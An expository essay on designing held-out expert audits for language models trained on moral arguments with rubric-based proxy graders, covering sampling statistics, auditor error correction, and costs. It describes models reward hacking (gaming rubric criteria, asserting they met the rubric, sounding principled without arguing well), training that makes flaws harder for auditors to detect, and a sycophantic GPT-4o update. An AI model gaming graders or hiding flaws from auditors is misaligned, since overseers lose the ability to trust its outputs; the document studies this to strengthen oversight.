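# Held-out expert audits and spot checks for proxy-graded moral arguments

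## Proxy graders, held-out audits and questions without an agreed answer

In a held-out expert audit, specialists whom the developer trusts grade a small random sample of a language model's outputs during training, and the developer keeps their grades out of the training process. "Audit" here means grading outputs, not inspecting the model's internals. The check is useful when a cheap automatic scorer stands in for the quality developers want. Moral argument is one of the harder cases, because nobody has a list of correct answers to test the scorer against. Nobody appears to have run the whole design on moral arguments, so the case for it has to draw on related work.

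### Training against a proxy

In the reinforcement learning discussed here, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In mathematics, the grader can compare a final answer with the known one. Open-ended writing has no known answer, so a common substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers.

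A scorer of this kind is a proxy grader. It may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences, or a language model that applies a rubric. Developers choose it because it is cheap enough to score everything. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge as their reference, but it cost about twenty times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

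In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) calculate an answer's reward from weighted criteria. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe what it should avoid. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each negative criterion it avoids. The reward is this total divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so it falls between 0 and 1.

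Moral rubrics of this form already exist. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral cases, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and whether it explains how they interact. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), 13 language models wrote rubrics for 500 dilemmas, with weights from −3 to +3.

In a made-up case, a surgeon makes a slip during an operation, the patient dies of something unrelated, and the model must argue whether the hospital should tell the family about the slip. The rubric gives 3 points for identifying the conflict between candour and sparing the family distress, 2 for considering public trust in the hospital, 2 for answering an objection and 1 for a clear conclusion. It deducts 2 for dismissing one side without argument. An answer that meets all four criteria and avoids the deduction gets full marks.

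Suppose that answer mainly argues that patients have a right to information about their own care, so the hospital must tell the family. The right belonged to the patient, and the argument doesn't explain why it passes to relatives. No criterion covers this gap. A rival answer that supplies the missing reason but skips the objection scores 8 out of 10, so the update moves the model towards the answer with the gap.

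### Reward hacking in moral prose

Reward hacking means raising the proxy's score in ways that do not improve quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the proxy's score and true quality tend to rise together. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rarely or never used in developing the grader. For these outputs, surface features that usually accompany quality (length, layout, an authoritative tone) can be enough to produce a high score.

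Some hacks are very simple. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. In the training runs behind *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers received rubric credit for asserting that they were correct or that they met the rubric. The remedy was a second grading in which the judge had to quote supporting text and could not award credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. At one checkpoint in that work, in 41.2% of cases, the grader gave full rubric credit to all eight answers to the same prompt and so did not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

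A moral argument could similarly announce weighty considerations on both sides without weighing them, or name Kant and Mill without using their ideas. It can also have headings, numbered steps and a firm "therefore" when its conclusion doesn't follow. Graders come to reward these features because good arguments often have them too. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* instructs rubric writers not to name or rely on moral theories, which should remove direct credit for name-dropping, but the names may still make an argument seem learned to the grader.

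Some evidence suggests that models already sound better than they argue. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They had a language model sort the responses by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, a psychological scheme that runs from fear of punishment up to universal principle. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, and the models used much the same high-principled language for a runaway trolley as for stolen food. Some models paired that language with a choice that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues propose the label "moral ventriloquism". However, their results depend on a model's judgment, and appealing to high principle in every dilemma is odd but not necessarily bad argument.

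A Google DeepMind training run more closely resembles the case considered here. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model argue 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, each from five ethical frameworks, eight answers at a time. The same model then compared the answers in pairs for argument quality, and the winners earned the reward. Between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, "because" and "though" became rarer, and "thus" became more common.

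On outside tests, the trained model was steadier but, by the available measures, no wiser. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. However, its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a personal problem in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%. The fable test does not measure the quality of an argument, and no person graded the arguments the trained model wrote. Without an expert audit, we can't tell whether they improved or only became more emphatic.

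This run also moved the model away from caveats, but a different grader might well have pushed it towards displays of balance. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of suspicious mannerisms and has to follow the reasoning in each argument.

### Verdicts and arguments

Checking an argument's verdict, meaning the moral conclusion it reaches, would be simpler than checking the argument's quality, but there is no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, yet people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Ethics is a prime example. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, however hard it may be to find out, because people agree on what would settle it.

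Cooper and colleagues address this obstacle by claiming that, on philosophical issues, experts find it easier and less contentious to evaluate an argument than a conclusion. It is easier still, they say, when the argument is presented in the context of what others have already said. They add that it sometimes helps to rate one dimension at a time, such as how central an objection is, and that judging arguments is ultimately useful for reaching conclusions.

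In their illustration, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob replies. He might say that the theory counts only consequences, while our intuitions about trolley cases seem to depend on other things as well. Or he might say that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that both replies are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them, and that the trolley reply is more central to the theory. How much a reply matters also depends a good deal on context. If Alice limited her claim to finite cases at the start, the point about infinity becomes almost irrelevant.

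An item from their dataset, a mock proof that one can derive an "ought" from an "is", shows the contrast more clearly: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because reporting someone's moral belief is not making a moral claim. Another critique is that the premise that all her beliefs are true introduces the "ought", because it commits the speaker to whatever she thinks people ought to do. Three expert raters scored the mistaken critique at or near 0 out of 1 and the sound one at or near 1, without having to settle whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9, which was one of its largest errors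 on the dataset and the kind of error that a model in training could learn to exploit.

Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically. They appeal instead to the record of philosophy, where few large debates have ever ended, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This record supports the claim that experts can recognise a serious argument. It is weaker evidence that they can score a mediocre one, or keep their dislike of a verdict out of the grade. Those are empirical questions, on which the team has gathered a good deal of data. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 1,461 arguments by August 2026.

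The further claim, that judging arguments helps with conclusions, needs more caution in a training setting. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped for much the same effect but saw no improvement in moral judgment, though their judge was a small model grading itself. An audit does not depend on this claim, since it requires only that experts can tell a good argument from a bad one. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its protocol asks a model critical questions about 200 ambiguous dilemmas and scores the model's defence but not its verdict.

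### What makes an audit held-out

A held-out audit meets three conditions. The auditors grade a representative sample of the model's outputs, not a handful that someone found striking. They are trusted and independent of the proxy. Their grades are never used in the reward.

Trusting an expert's grade means treating it as better than the proxy's, but not as the truth. Audits use people for their independence, since a stronger language model would be cheaper. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained against one model judge could learn outputs that misled other model judges too. People can also lack independence. A philosopher who grades with the training rubric will notice where the proxy misapplied a criterion, but may pass over whatever the rubric leaves out, like the missing step in the hospital argument.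 Mahmoud and colleagues treat these as separate failures, the first of the grader and the second of the rubric's design. To catch what the rubric leaves out, an auditor needs to give a holistic rating, which is one overall judgment made without adding up criteria.

The ban on feeding grades into the reward needs the most defence of these conditions, because expert grades are valuable and leaving them out of training looks wasteful. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defends it with a numerical example. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. A developer who trains first, tests at the end, discards failures and tries another idea will finish with a well-behaved model half the time, because 9% of ideas produce a well-behaved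 model that passes and 9% produce a badly behaved one that passes. A developer who builds the test into the reward will probably stay near 10%, provided the test is easy to get round, because training then turns detectable faults into undetectable ones. The essay compares two donors who want to give a prize to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, and ends up paying the first passer-by who translates it with a chatbot.

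The figure of one half depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of ideas work and the test is twice as likely to pass a good model as a bad one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Developers also use earlier test results to guide their next attempt, so a test can become less informative even if it is never part of the reward. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the clean split between training and testing. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behaviour, and that some proxies belong in training while others are better held in reserve. Even on that view, what a developer can still measure depends on what they leave out of training.

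A laboratory must choose whether to use each expert grade to train its proxy grader or to audit it, because a grade used in training can no longer serve as an independent check. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on work with the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, describes a model judge that improved markedly after training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques. A laboratory could use its experts' time this way to get a better judge, but the judge would still be a proxy, and the report identifies reward hacking as a major expected challenge once models train against such judges.

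### Measurement, alarm and deterrence

A laboratory may want an audit to measure the proxy–expert gap, which is how far the proxy's scores exceed the experts' scores on the same outputs. The size of the gap alone means little, because experts may mark more harshly than the rubric grader, which would produce a gap before training begins. For this reason, Yang and colleagues do not interpret the gap's size in their own work with two model judges. They look instead for the proxy's score rising while the better judge's score falls. An audit that uses this method needs outputs from more than one point in training, so a small sample has fewer outputs at each point.

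An audit can also trigger a decision to stop a run or roll a model back. OpenAI had something like this in April 2025, when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how the company decided to launch anyway because of the user data. The model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. Their unease was still informative, but OpenAI gave the metrics priority, partly because nobody had settled beforehand how much weight the testers' impressions should carry. OpenAI has since committed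 to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

An audit may be meant to deter gaming as well as measure it. Tax inspectors read few returns, but the possibility of inspection may make taxpayers more honest on all of them. A model in training doesn't anticipate audits this way by default. Its behaviour changes when its weights change, so an audit can discourage gaming only if a bad grade affects the training process. The obvious method is to penalise bad grades in the reward, but then the audit is no longer held out. Discarding failed runs and choosing among the rest applies less pressure, but it still selects for models that please the auditors. A laboratory that wants both deterrence and measurement would do well to use separate samples for each, and possibly separate readers.

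### A laboratory with 200,000 arguments

To illustrate these questions, suppose a laboratory trains a model on 200,000 moral arguments, with eight answers to each of 25,000 dilemmas. A rubric grader scores all of them, and the laboratory can also pay for a few hundred expert readings. This scale is realistic, since Liu and colleagues trained on about 117,000 prompts. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026) reported for NPR in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* that a growing number of AI companies have been hiring philosophers, so the supply of expert readers is realistic too.

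Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique together with its target text. At ten minutes each, 300 readings take 50 hours. Reading all 200,000 arguments would take one philosopher more than 33,000 hours, or about seventeen years of full-time work. If experts read only 300, the audit rate (the share of outputs that experts read) is 0.15%, or about one argument in 667.

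## Sampling theory: how much the experts must read

The precision of an average depends on how many arguments the experts read and hardly at all on their share of the pool, so an audit rate as low as 0.15% can still be informative. The variance of a sample average includes a factor of 1 − n/N, where n is the number of readings and N is the size of the pool. With 300 readings from 200,000 arguments, the factor is 0.9985. If the laboratory had trained on two million arguments, the same 300 readings would give an almost equally precise estimate.

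This holds only if the laboratory picks arguments at random. It should also take no more than one answer per dilemma, because the same model wrote all eight and they probably share flaws. If flaws correlate at 0.5 within a dilemma and experts read all eight answers to each one, 300 readings give only about as much information as 67 independent ones.

Most of the calculations below treat an argument as either sound or flawed. "Flawed" means it has a gap or mistake that an expert ought to mark down, like the missing step in the hospital argument.

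### Finding a flaw at all

Suppose a fraction q of the arguments have a certain flaw. A randomly chosen argument lacks it with probability 1 − q, so the chance that n readings include at least one example is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance, the experts must read 59 arguments if the flaw affects 5% of the pool, 299 if it affects 1%, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. At 0.1%, the laboratory's 300 readings would include an example only 26% of the time.

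An expert can also read a flawed argument and overlook the flaw. If auditors catch 60% of flaws (an assumed figure), q in the formula becomes 0.6q. The required number of readings then rises from 59 to 99, or from 299 to 498.

If the experts find nothing, the laboratory can use the same formula to estimate how common the flaw could still be. Setting (1 − q)^n to 0.05 and solving for q gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean readings, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the flaw affects less than about 1% of the pool, which could still mean up to about 2,000 flawed arguments. If the experts detect only 60% of the flawed arguments they read, the limit rises to about 1.7%, or some 3,300 arguments.

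Missing a rare flaw may matter less in training than in, say, a drug trial, because a hack that raises the score tends to spread. Experts who miss it when it appears in 0.1% of arguments can still catch it when it reaches 5%, although by then the model has learned it.

### Measuring how common flaws are

Estimating a rate takes more reading than finding one example of a common flaw. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the flaw rate and n is the number of arguments read. To measure a rate of 20% to within five percentage points, the experts must read about 246 arguments. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a margin of two points requires about 1,537.

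The laboratory's 300 readings would therefore give a decent estimate at one checkpoint (a saved version of the model). However, as discussed in the previous section, the proxy–expert gap at one checkpoint is not very informative, and the laboratory needs to know whether quality changes during training. Comparing checkpoints takes more readings because both measurements have sampling error. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% flaw rate from a 30% one, at the usual 5% significance level, the experts must read about 290 arguments from each checkpoint.

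If the laboratory splits its 300 readings evenly between two checkpoints, it has only a 52% chance of detecting that rise. It could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points or more. Using the same dilemmas at both checkpoints helps, because some dilemmas are harder to argue about than others and comparing them in pairs removes part of that variation. If flaws on the same dilemma correlate at 0.3 across the two checkpoints, about 205 dilemmas are enough, each read once per checkpoint.

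### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

So far, every flag has been correct. Real auditors also flag sound arguments, and these false alarms can outnumber the real flaws. The observed flag rate is a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

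Suppose auditors catch 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 22.5% of sound arguments. If they flag 30% of what they read, the true rate of flawed arguments is (0.30 − 0.225)/(0.60 − 0.225), or 20%. Out of every 100 arguments, they correctly flag 12 of the 20 flawed ones and wrongly flag 18 of the 80 sound ones, so more than half of their flags are mistakes.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and treat human labels as the truth. They show that an imperfect judge can either overstate or understate a model's accuracy. A judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. In an audit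 of moral arguments, the same algebra applies to the experts, who are now the imperfect test, and planted errors can be used to meastheir detection rate.

The correction makes the estimate much less precise. It divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, here 0.375, which multiplies the sampling error by about 2.7. With 300 readings, the estimate of 20% has a margin of nearly 14 points, even if the laboratory knows the auditors' error rates exactly. Getting the margin back to five points takes about 2,300 readings, compared with 246 for perfect auditors.

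The laboratory must also estimate those error rates, which adds uncertainty. If it tests the auditors on 50 planted errors and 50 arguments that it has good reason to think sound, the margin grows to about 29 points, which is too wide for the audit to rule out much. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the test items unevenly, with more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. Here that means more sound arguments, because four-fifths of the pool is sound and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of those arguments. Using 77 sound arguments and 23 planted errors reduces the margin to about 26 points. Testing the auditors only on planted errors would provide no estimate of the false-alarm rate, which is the more important of the two rates here.

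Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging case, in which about 200 human-labelled examples produce an interval shorter than 0.1. But that interval is unusually short because the corrected accuracy is zero and they cut intervals off at zero.

The auditors' error rates may also change as the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a detection rate that exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.38 for one model's answers and by only 0.09 for the other's. Detection there meant recognising correct answers, but the algebra is the same. In one of the two subjects, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

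The same reversal could easily happen between two checkpoints if training teaches the model to hide its flaws. Suppose the true flaw rate rises from 20% to 30% while the auditors' detection rate falls from 60% to 45%, because the flawed arguments have become more persuasive. The auditors now flag 29.25% of arguments, slightly fewer than before. Applying the old correction gives an estimated flaw rate of 18%, and the laboratory wrongly concludes that the model has improved. Reading more arguments would only make the laboratory more confident in that conclusion. It can guard against this error by planting flaws in arguments from the later checkpoint and measuring detection again.

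### Shared bias and second ratings

Averaging more readings reduces errors that vary independently between readings, but not an error they all share. If the auditors all mark down arguments for a verdict they dislike, and this adds five percentage points to the measured flaw rate, going from 300 readings to 3,000 lowers the typical total error only from 5.5 points to 5.1. The confidence interval narrows, but around a rate that is still about five points too high.

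Adding auditors doesn't remove a bias they share. For m auditors whose errors each have variance v and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which approaches ρv as m grows.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this effect in language models. They had 32 models label items from three language-inference tasks in which many people had already labelled each item, then compared the panel's mix of labels with the people's. By squared error, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item, and an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most 4.0. Their formula splits the panel's error into the square of its average error and the variation its members share, and averaging removes neither.

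Those figures are for models judged against people, so they do not show how strongly philosophers' errors correlate. They do show that a laboratory can't make up for too few expert readings by adding a large panel of models. They also suggest hiring auditors from different philosophical traditions, since ten auditors from one department may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent auditors.

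If auditors' errors are partly independent, the laboratory can have a second expert read the same argument or have that expert read a new one. Let B be the variance in quality between arguments and W the variance between ratings of the same argument. With n arguments and k ratings of each, the variance of the overall average is B/n + W/(nk). For a fixed number of readings, nk, the second term is constant and the first is smallest when k is 1. A new argument therefore always improves the estimate of the average more than a second rating does, provided that both cost the same.

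*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this in practice. It found that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends the opposite. In simulations based on seven datasets, it found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible on the same budget.

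The disagreement is partly about what each evaluation measures. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings varied with the dataset and the metric, and that some metrics sensitive to the whole spread of responses needed 40 to 100 ratings per item. An audit can estimate an average flaw rate without collecting several ratings per item, which are necessary only if it must also estimate how much people disagree about each one.

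The laboratory still needs some second ratings to tell disagreement between experts from differences between arguments. Second ratings also make sense when each item takes a long time to prepare. If B and W are equal and writing a planted error takes four times as long as reading it, the best allocation is two ratings per planted error.

A second reading also helps when the laboratory has to act on a particular argument. With the error rates above, only 40% of flagged arguments are flawed. If an independent second auditor reads just the flagged arguments, 64% of those flagged twice are flawed. This adds 30% to the reading and gives engineers a set of examples with a smaller share of false alarms.

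### Choosing arguments by proxy score

The laboratory already has a proxy score for every argument and can use these scores to decide what the experts read. In stratified sampling, it sorts the pool into bands by proxy score, draws a random sample from each band, and averages the results, weighting each band by its share of the pool.

Suppose 65% of arguments in the top-scoring tenth are flawed and 15% of the rest are, because successful hacks have collected at the top. The overall rate is then 20%. If the experts read 30 arguments from the top tenth and 270 from the rest, in proportion to size, the variance of the estimated overall rate is 14% lower than with a simple random sample of 300, since chance no longer affects how many top-scoring arguments they read.

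The laboratory may prefer to concentrate on the top band, where it expects problems. If the experts read 100 arguments there and 200 elsewhere, they will find about 95 flawed ones. Dividing 95 by 300 gives 32%, which is too high because the top band is overrepresented. The correct estimate weights each band's flaw rate by its share of all the arguments: 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%, which is 20% again. This allocation is probably a good choice for an audit of reward hacking, because it cuts the margin for the top band from 17 points to 9 while keeping the overall estimate about as precise as a simple random sample's.

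Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on data that people had already labelled in full, revealing each label only when a method requested it. The data covered three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. With labels for a quarter of the items, leaving out the score bands increased the squared error by 7% to 62% on the preference data and almost tripled it for some question-answering systems. As a simple starting point, Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to band size and taking the weighted average of the human labels.

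Uneven sampling was much riskier. When Liu, Zou and colleagues gave more labels to the bands where the automatic scorer seemed uncertain, the squared error fell by half for one system and rose by 72% for another. In the second case, the scorer rated the top-scoring answers as almost certainly good, so that band got five labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. A proxy grader that a model has learned to fool would fail in the same way, because it would be most confident about the arguments that most need checking. An auditor should therefore not use the proxy's confidence to decide how few top-scoring arguments to read.

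One safeguard is to choose some items uniformly at random. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to predict where the automatic labels are wrong, samples items in proportion to the predicted error, and mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. In an audit, the uniform sample would give the experts some chance of finding a hack that nobody had anticipated.

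With a few hundred readings, the number of bands should also stay small. One of the preference datasets had four task groups with ten bands each, and with 100 labels, 30 of the 40 bands received only two each. Five bands per group worked better. A laboratory could instead use some early readings to learn which bands vary most, but Liu, Zou and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from such a procedure covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

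### Combining expert and proxy scores

The laboratory can also use the proxy's scores to adjust the experts' average. Suppose the proxy, a rubric grader, gives an average score of 0.85 across all 200,000 arguments and 0.87 across the 300 that the experts read, while the experts' average for those 300 is 0.62. The experts' average is 0.25 below the proxy's on the sample. Subtracting 0.25 from the proxy's average for the whole pool gives 0.60 as an estimate of the average the experts would give all 200,000 arguments. This is lower than 0.62 because the sampled arguments happened to have slightly higher proxy scores than the pool as a whole.

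Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that it is algebraically the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians introduced in the 1970s. The 0.25 is the proxy–expert gap, so the method estimates the gap and corrects for it in one step. With random sampling, the estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is, though a poor proxy makes it less precise.

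A refinement multiplies the adjustment by a coefficient b:

estimate = experts' average + b × (proxy's average on the pool − proxy's average on the sample)

With b = 1 this is the original difference estimator, and with b = 0 it doesn't use the proxy scores. When the pool is very large, the variance of the estimate is the variance of (expert score − b × proxy score) divided by n. The b that minimizes this variance is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. With this b, the variance is 1 − r² times what it would be with b = 0, where r is the correlation between proxy and expert scores.

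The table shows what this means for 300 readings. Each entry is the effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of ordinary expert readings that would give an equally narrow confidence interval. The last column assumes that the two sets of scores are equally spread out.

| Correlation r | Best coefficient | Coefficient fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
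| 0.9 | 1,579 | 1,500 |
| 0.7 | 588 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 330 | 214 |
| 0.1 | 303 | 167 |

The proxy greatly reduces how much the experts must read only when it agrees closely with them, and over-optimisation breaks that agreement. A proxy that correlates at 0.7 with the experts before training nearly halves the reading. If the correlation has fallen to 0.3 by the end of training, the reduction is about 10%, and a laboratory that kept b at 1 would do better to ignore the proxy. If the grader gives every answer full marks, as the one in *OPD Before RL* often did at one checkpoint, its scores can't help to sort the pool or adjust the average.

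The falling correlation is a useful warning, and the audit measures it without extra reading. The measurement is rough, though. With 150 readings at each of two checkpoints, a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

Even a proxy that nobody has gamed gives limited help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*) proved that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can improve on the factor 1/(1 − r²). If the judge is right no more often than the model it judges, they showed, r² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. In their experiments on two benchmarks, gains above a factor of two appeared only when strong judges assessed much weaker models. They note that the limit may not apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. Moral argument could be such a case,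 but a cheap grader in a training run is often no stronger than the model it scores.

Measured savings can be smaller still. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the method with a fitted coefficient saved 7% to 8% of labels on a correctness benchmark and under 3% on a human-preference benchmark. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) warns that an inaccurate automatic grader can increase the number of human labels needed.

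Estimating b also adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed scores, the fitted method beats the experts' plain average only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is about 0.06 with 300 readings at one checkpoint and 0.19 with 30 readings at each of ten checkpoints. Pooling the readings from all the checkpoints to estimate a single correction would avoid this problem but introduce a worse one, bias. Mozer shows that if the proxy's average error differs between two groups, a pooled correction biases the comparison by that difference, however many labels are collected. In a run with reward hacking, the proxy's error changes between checkpoints by definition.

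The laboratory could instead correct the proxy's verdicts with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using the expert readings to estimate the proxy's detection and false-alarm rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference. For example, with a true flaw rate of 20%, a proxy with the error rates used above for auditors, and 300 expert readings that the laboratory treats as correct, the standard error is about 6.7 points with Rogan–Gladen, 2.9 with the plain difference estimator, 2.2 with the best coefficient, and 2.3 if the laboratory uses only the expert readings.

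Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the labelled examples come from a different population, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. A random audit doesn't need this protection, since its sample comes from the pool itself. Planted errors are not a random sample, so to correct the experts' own mistakes with them, the laboratory has to use Rogan–Gladen and assume equal error rates.

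Sampling in score bands and correcting the estimate with scores largely use the same information. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, after sampling in ten bands, even the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. A laboratory that samples by proxy score can usually leave out the correction and report a weighted average, which is easier to explain and avoids the error a poorly chosen coefficient would add.

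### Hours and money

Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI laboratories, advertises a job called *Expert Reviewer (PhD Degree or Professors Preferred)* at $50 to $70 an hour. The job is to check texts for logical inconsistencies and unclear reasoning, which is close to an auditor's work. Mercor's *Professor of Philosophy* advertisement offers $25 to $60 an hour for writing philosophy questions, so specialists in the subject do not necessarily earn more. The table uses the $50 to $70 range and the same ten minutes per reading as before, a time based on the experience of Cooper and colleagues.

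| Aim | Readings | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 5% of arguments | 59 | 10 | $490–$690 |
| The same, if auditors catch 60% of flaws | 99 | 17 | $830–$1,160 |
| Measure a 20% flaw rate to within five points | 246 | 41 | $2,050–$2,870 |
| 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 1% of arguments | 299 | 50 | $2,490–$3,490 |
| Tell 20% from 30% at two checkpoints | 580 | 97 | $4,830–$6,770 |
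| Measure a 20% rate to within five points with the fallible auditors above | 2,295 | 383 | $19,130–$26,780 |

These sums leave out recruitment, the company's fee, the writing of planted errors and the time experts spend discussing disagreements. Longer arguments would also cost more. If each took half an hour to read, every figure would triple. Even so, an audit of a few hundred readings is cheap for an organisation that can afford to train language models. Having experts read all 200,000 arguments would cost about $1.7 million to $2.3 million in pay.

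The measurement in the last row of the table costs almost ten times as much as it would with perfect auditors. A laboratory with a few thousand dollars to spare might therefore do better to spend it on making its auditors more accurate, by choosing them carefully or giving them more time with each argument, than on more readings of the same quality. If detection rose to 80% and false alarms fell to 10%, about 570 readings would be enough.

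### How a held-out sample wears out

All these calculations assume that the laboratory decides in advance how much the experts will read, then analyses the results only once. In practice, it will look at the grades during training and act on them.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the laboratory audits a fresh sample at each of ten checkpoints, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The same problem arises if the laboratory keeps collecting expert readings until the result looks clear, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests, but this makes each test less sensitive.

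Another remedy is a test that stays valid however often the laboratory checks the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* describes a kind that works like a running bet. Suppose the laboratory wants to show that the flaw rate is below 20%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 for every sound argument and halves it for every flawed one. If the true rate is 20%, the score stays the same on average (0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1), and if the rate is higher, the score tends to fall. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The laboratory can therefore check the score after every reading and stop once it reaches 20. If the true rate is 10%, this takes about 80 readings on average.

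A different problem is that choosing a checkpoint by its audit result biases that result in the checkpoint's favor. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true flaw rate of 20% and the experts read 30 arguments from each. By luck, the best-looking checkpoint will have a measured rate of about 9%. If the laboratory picks that one and reports its audit score, it will claim to have halved a flaw rate that hasn't changed. The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, which is one reason a test stays reliable much longer when it is used to select among finished models than when models are trained against it.

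The damage is greater when each result influences the next decision. If a developer adjusts the rubric after every audit, keeps the changes that helped and audits the same dilemmas again, the model will gradually fit those dilemmas and those auditors' habits, even though its arguments are new each time. After enough rounds, the audit scores can rise without any improvement on other dilemmas.

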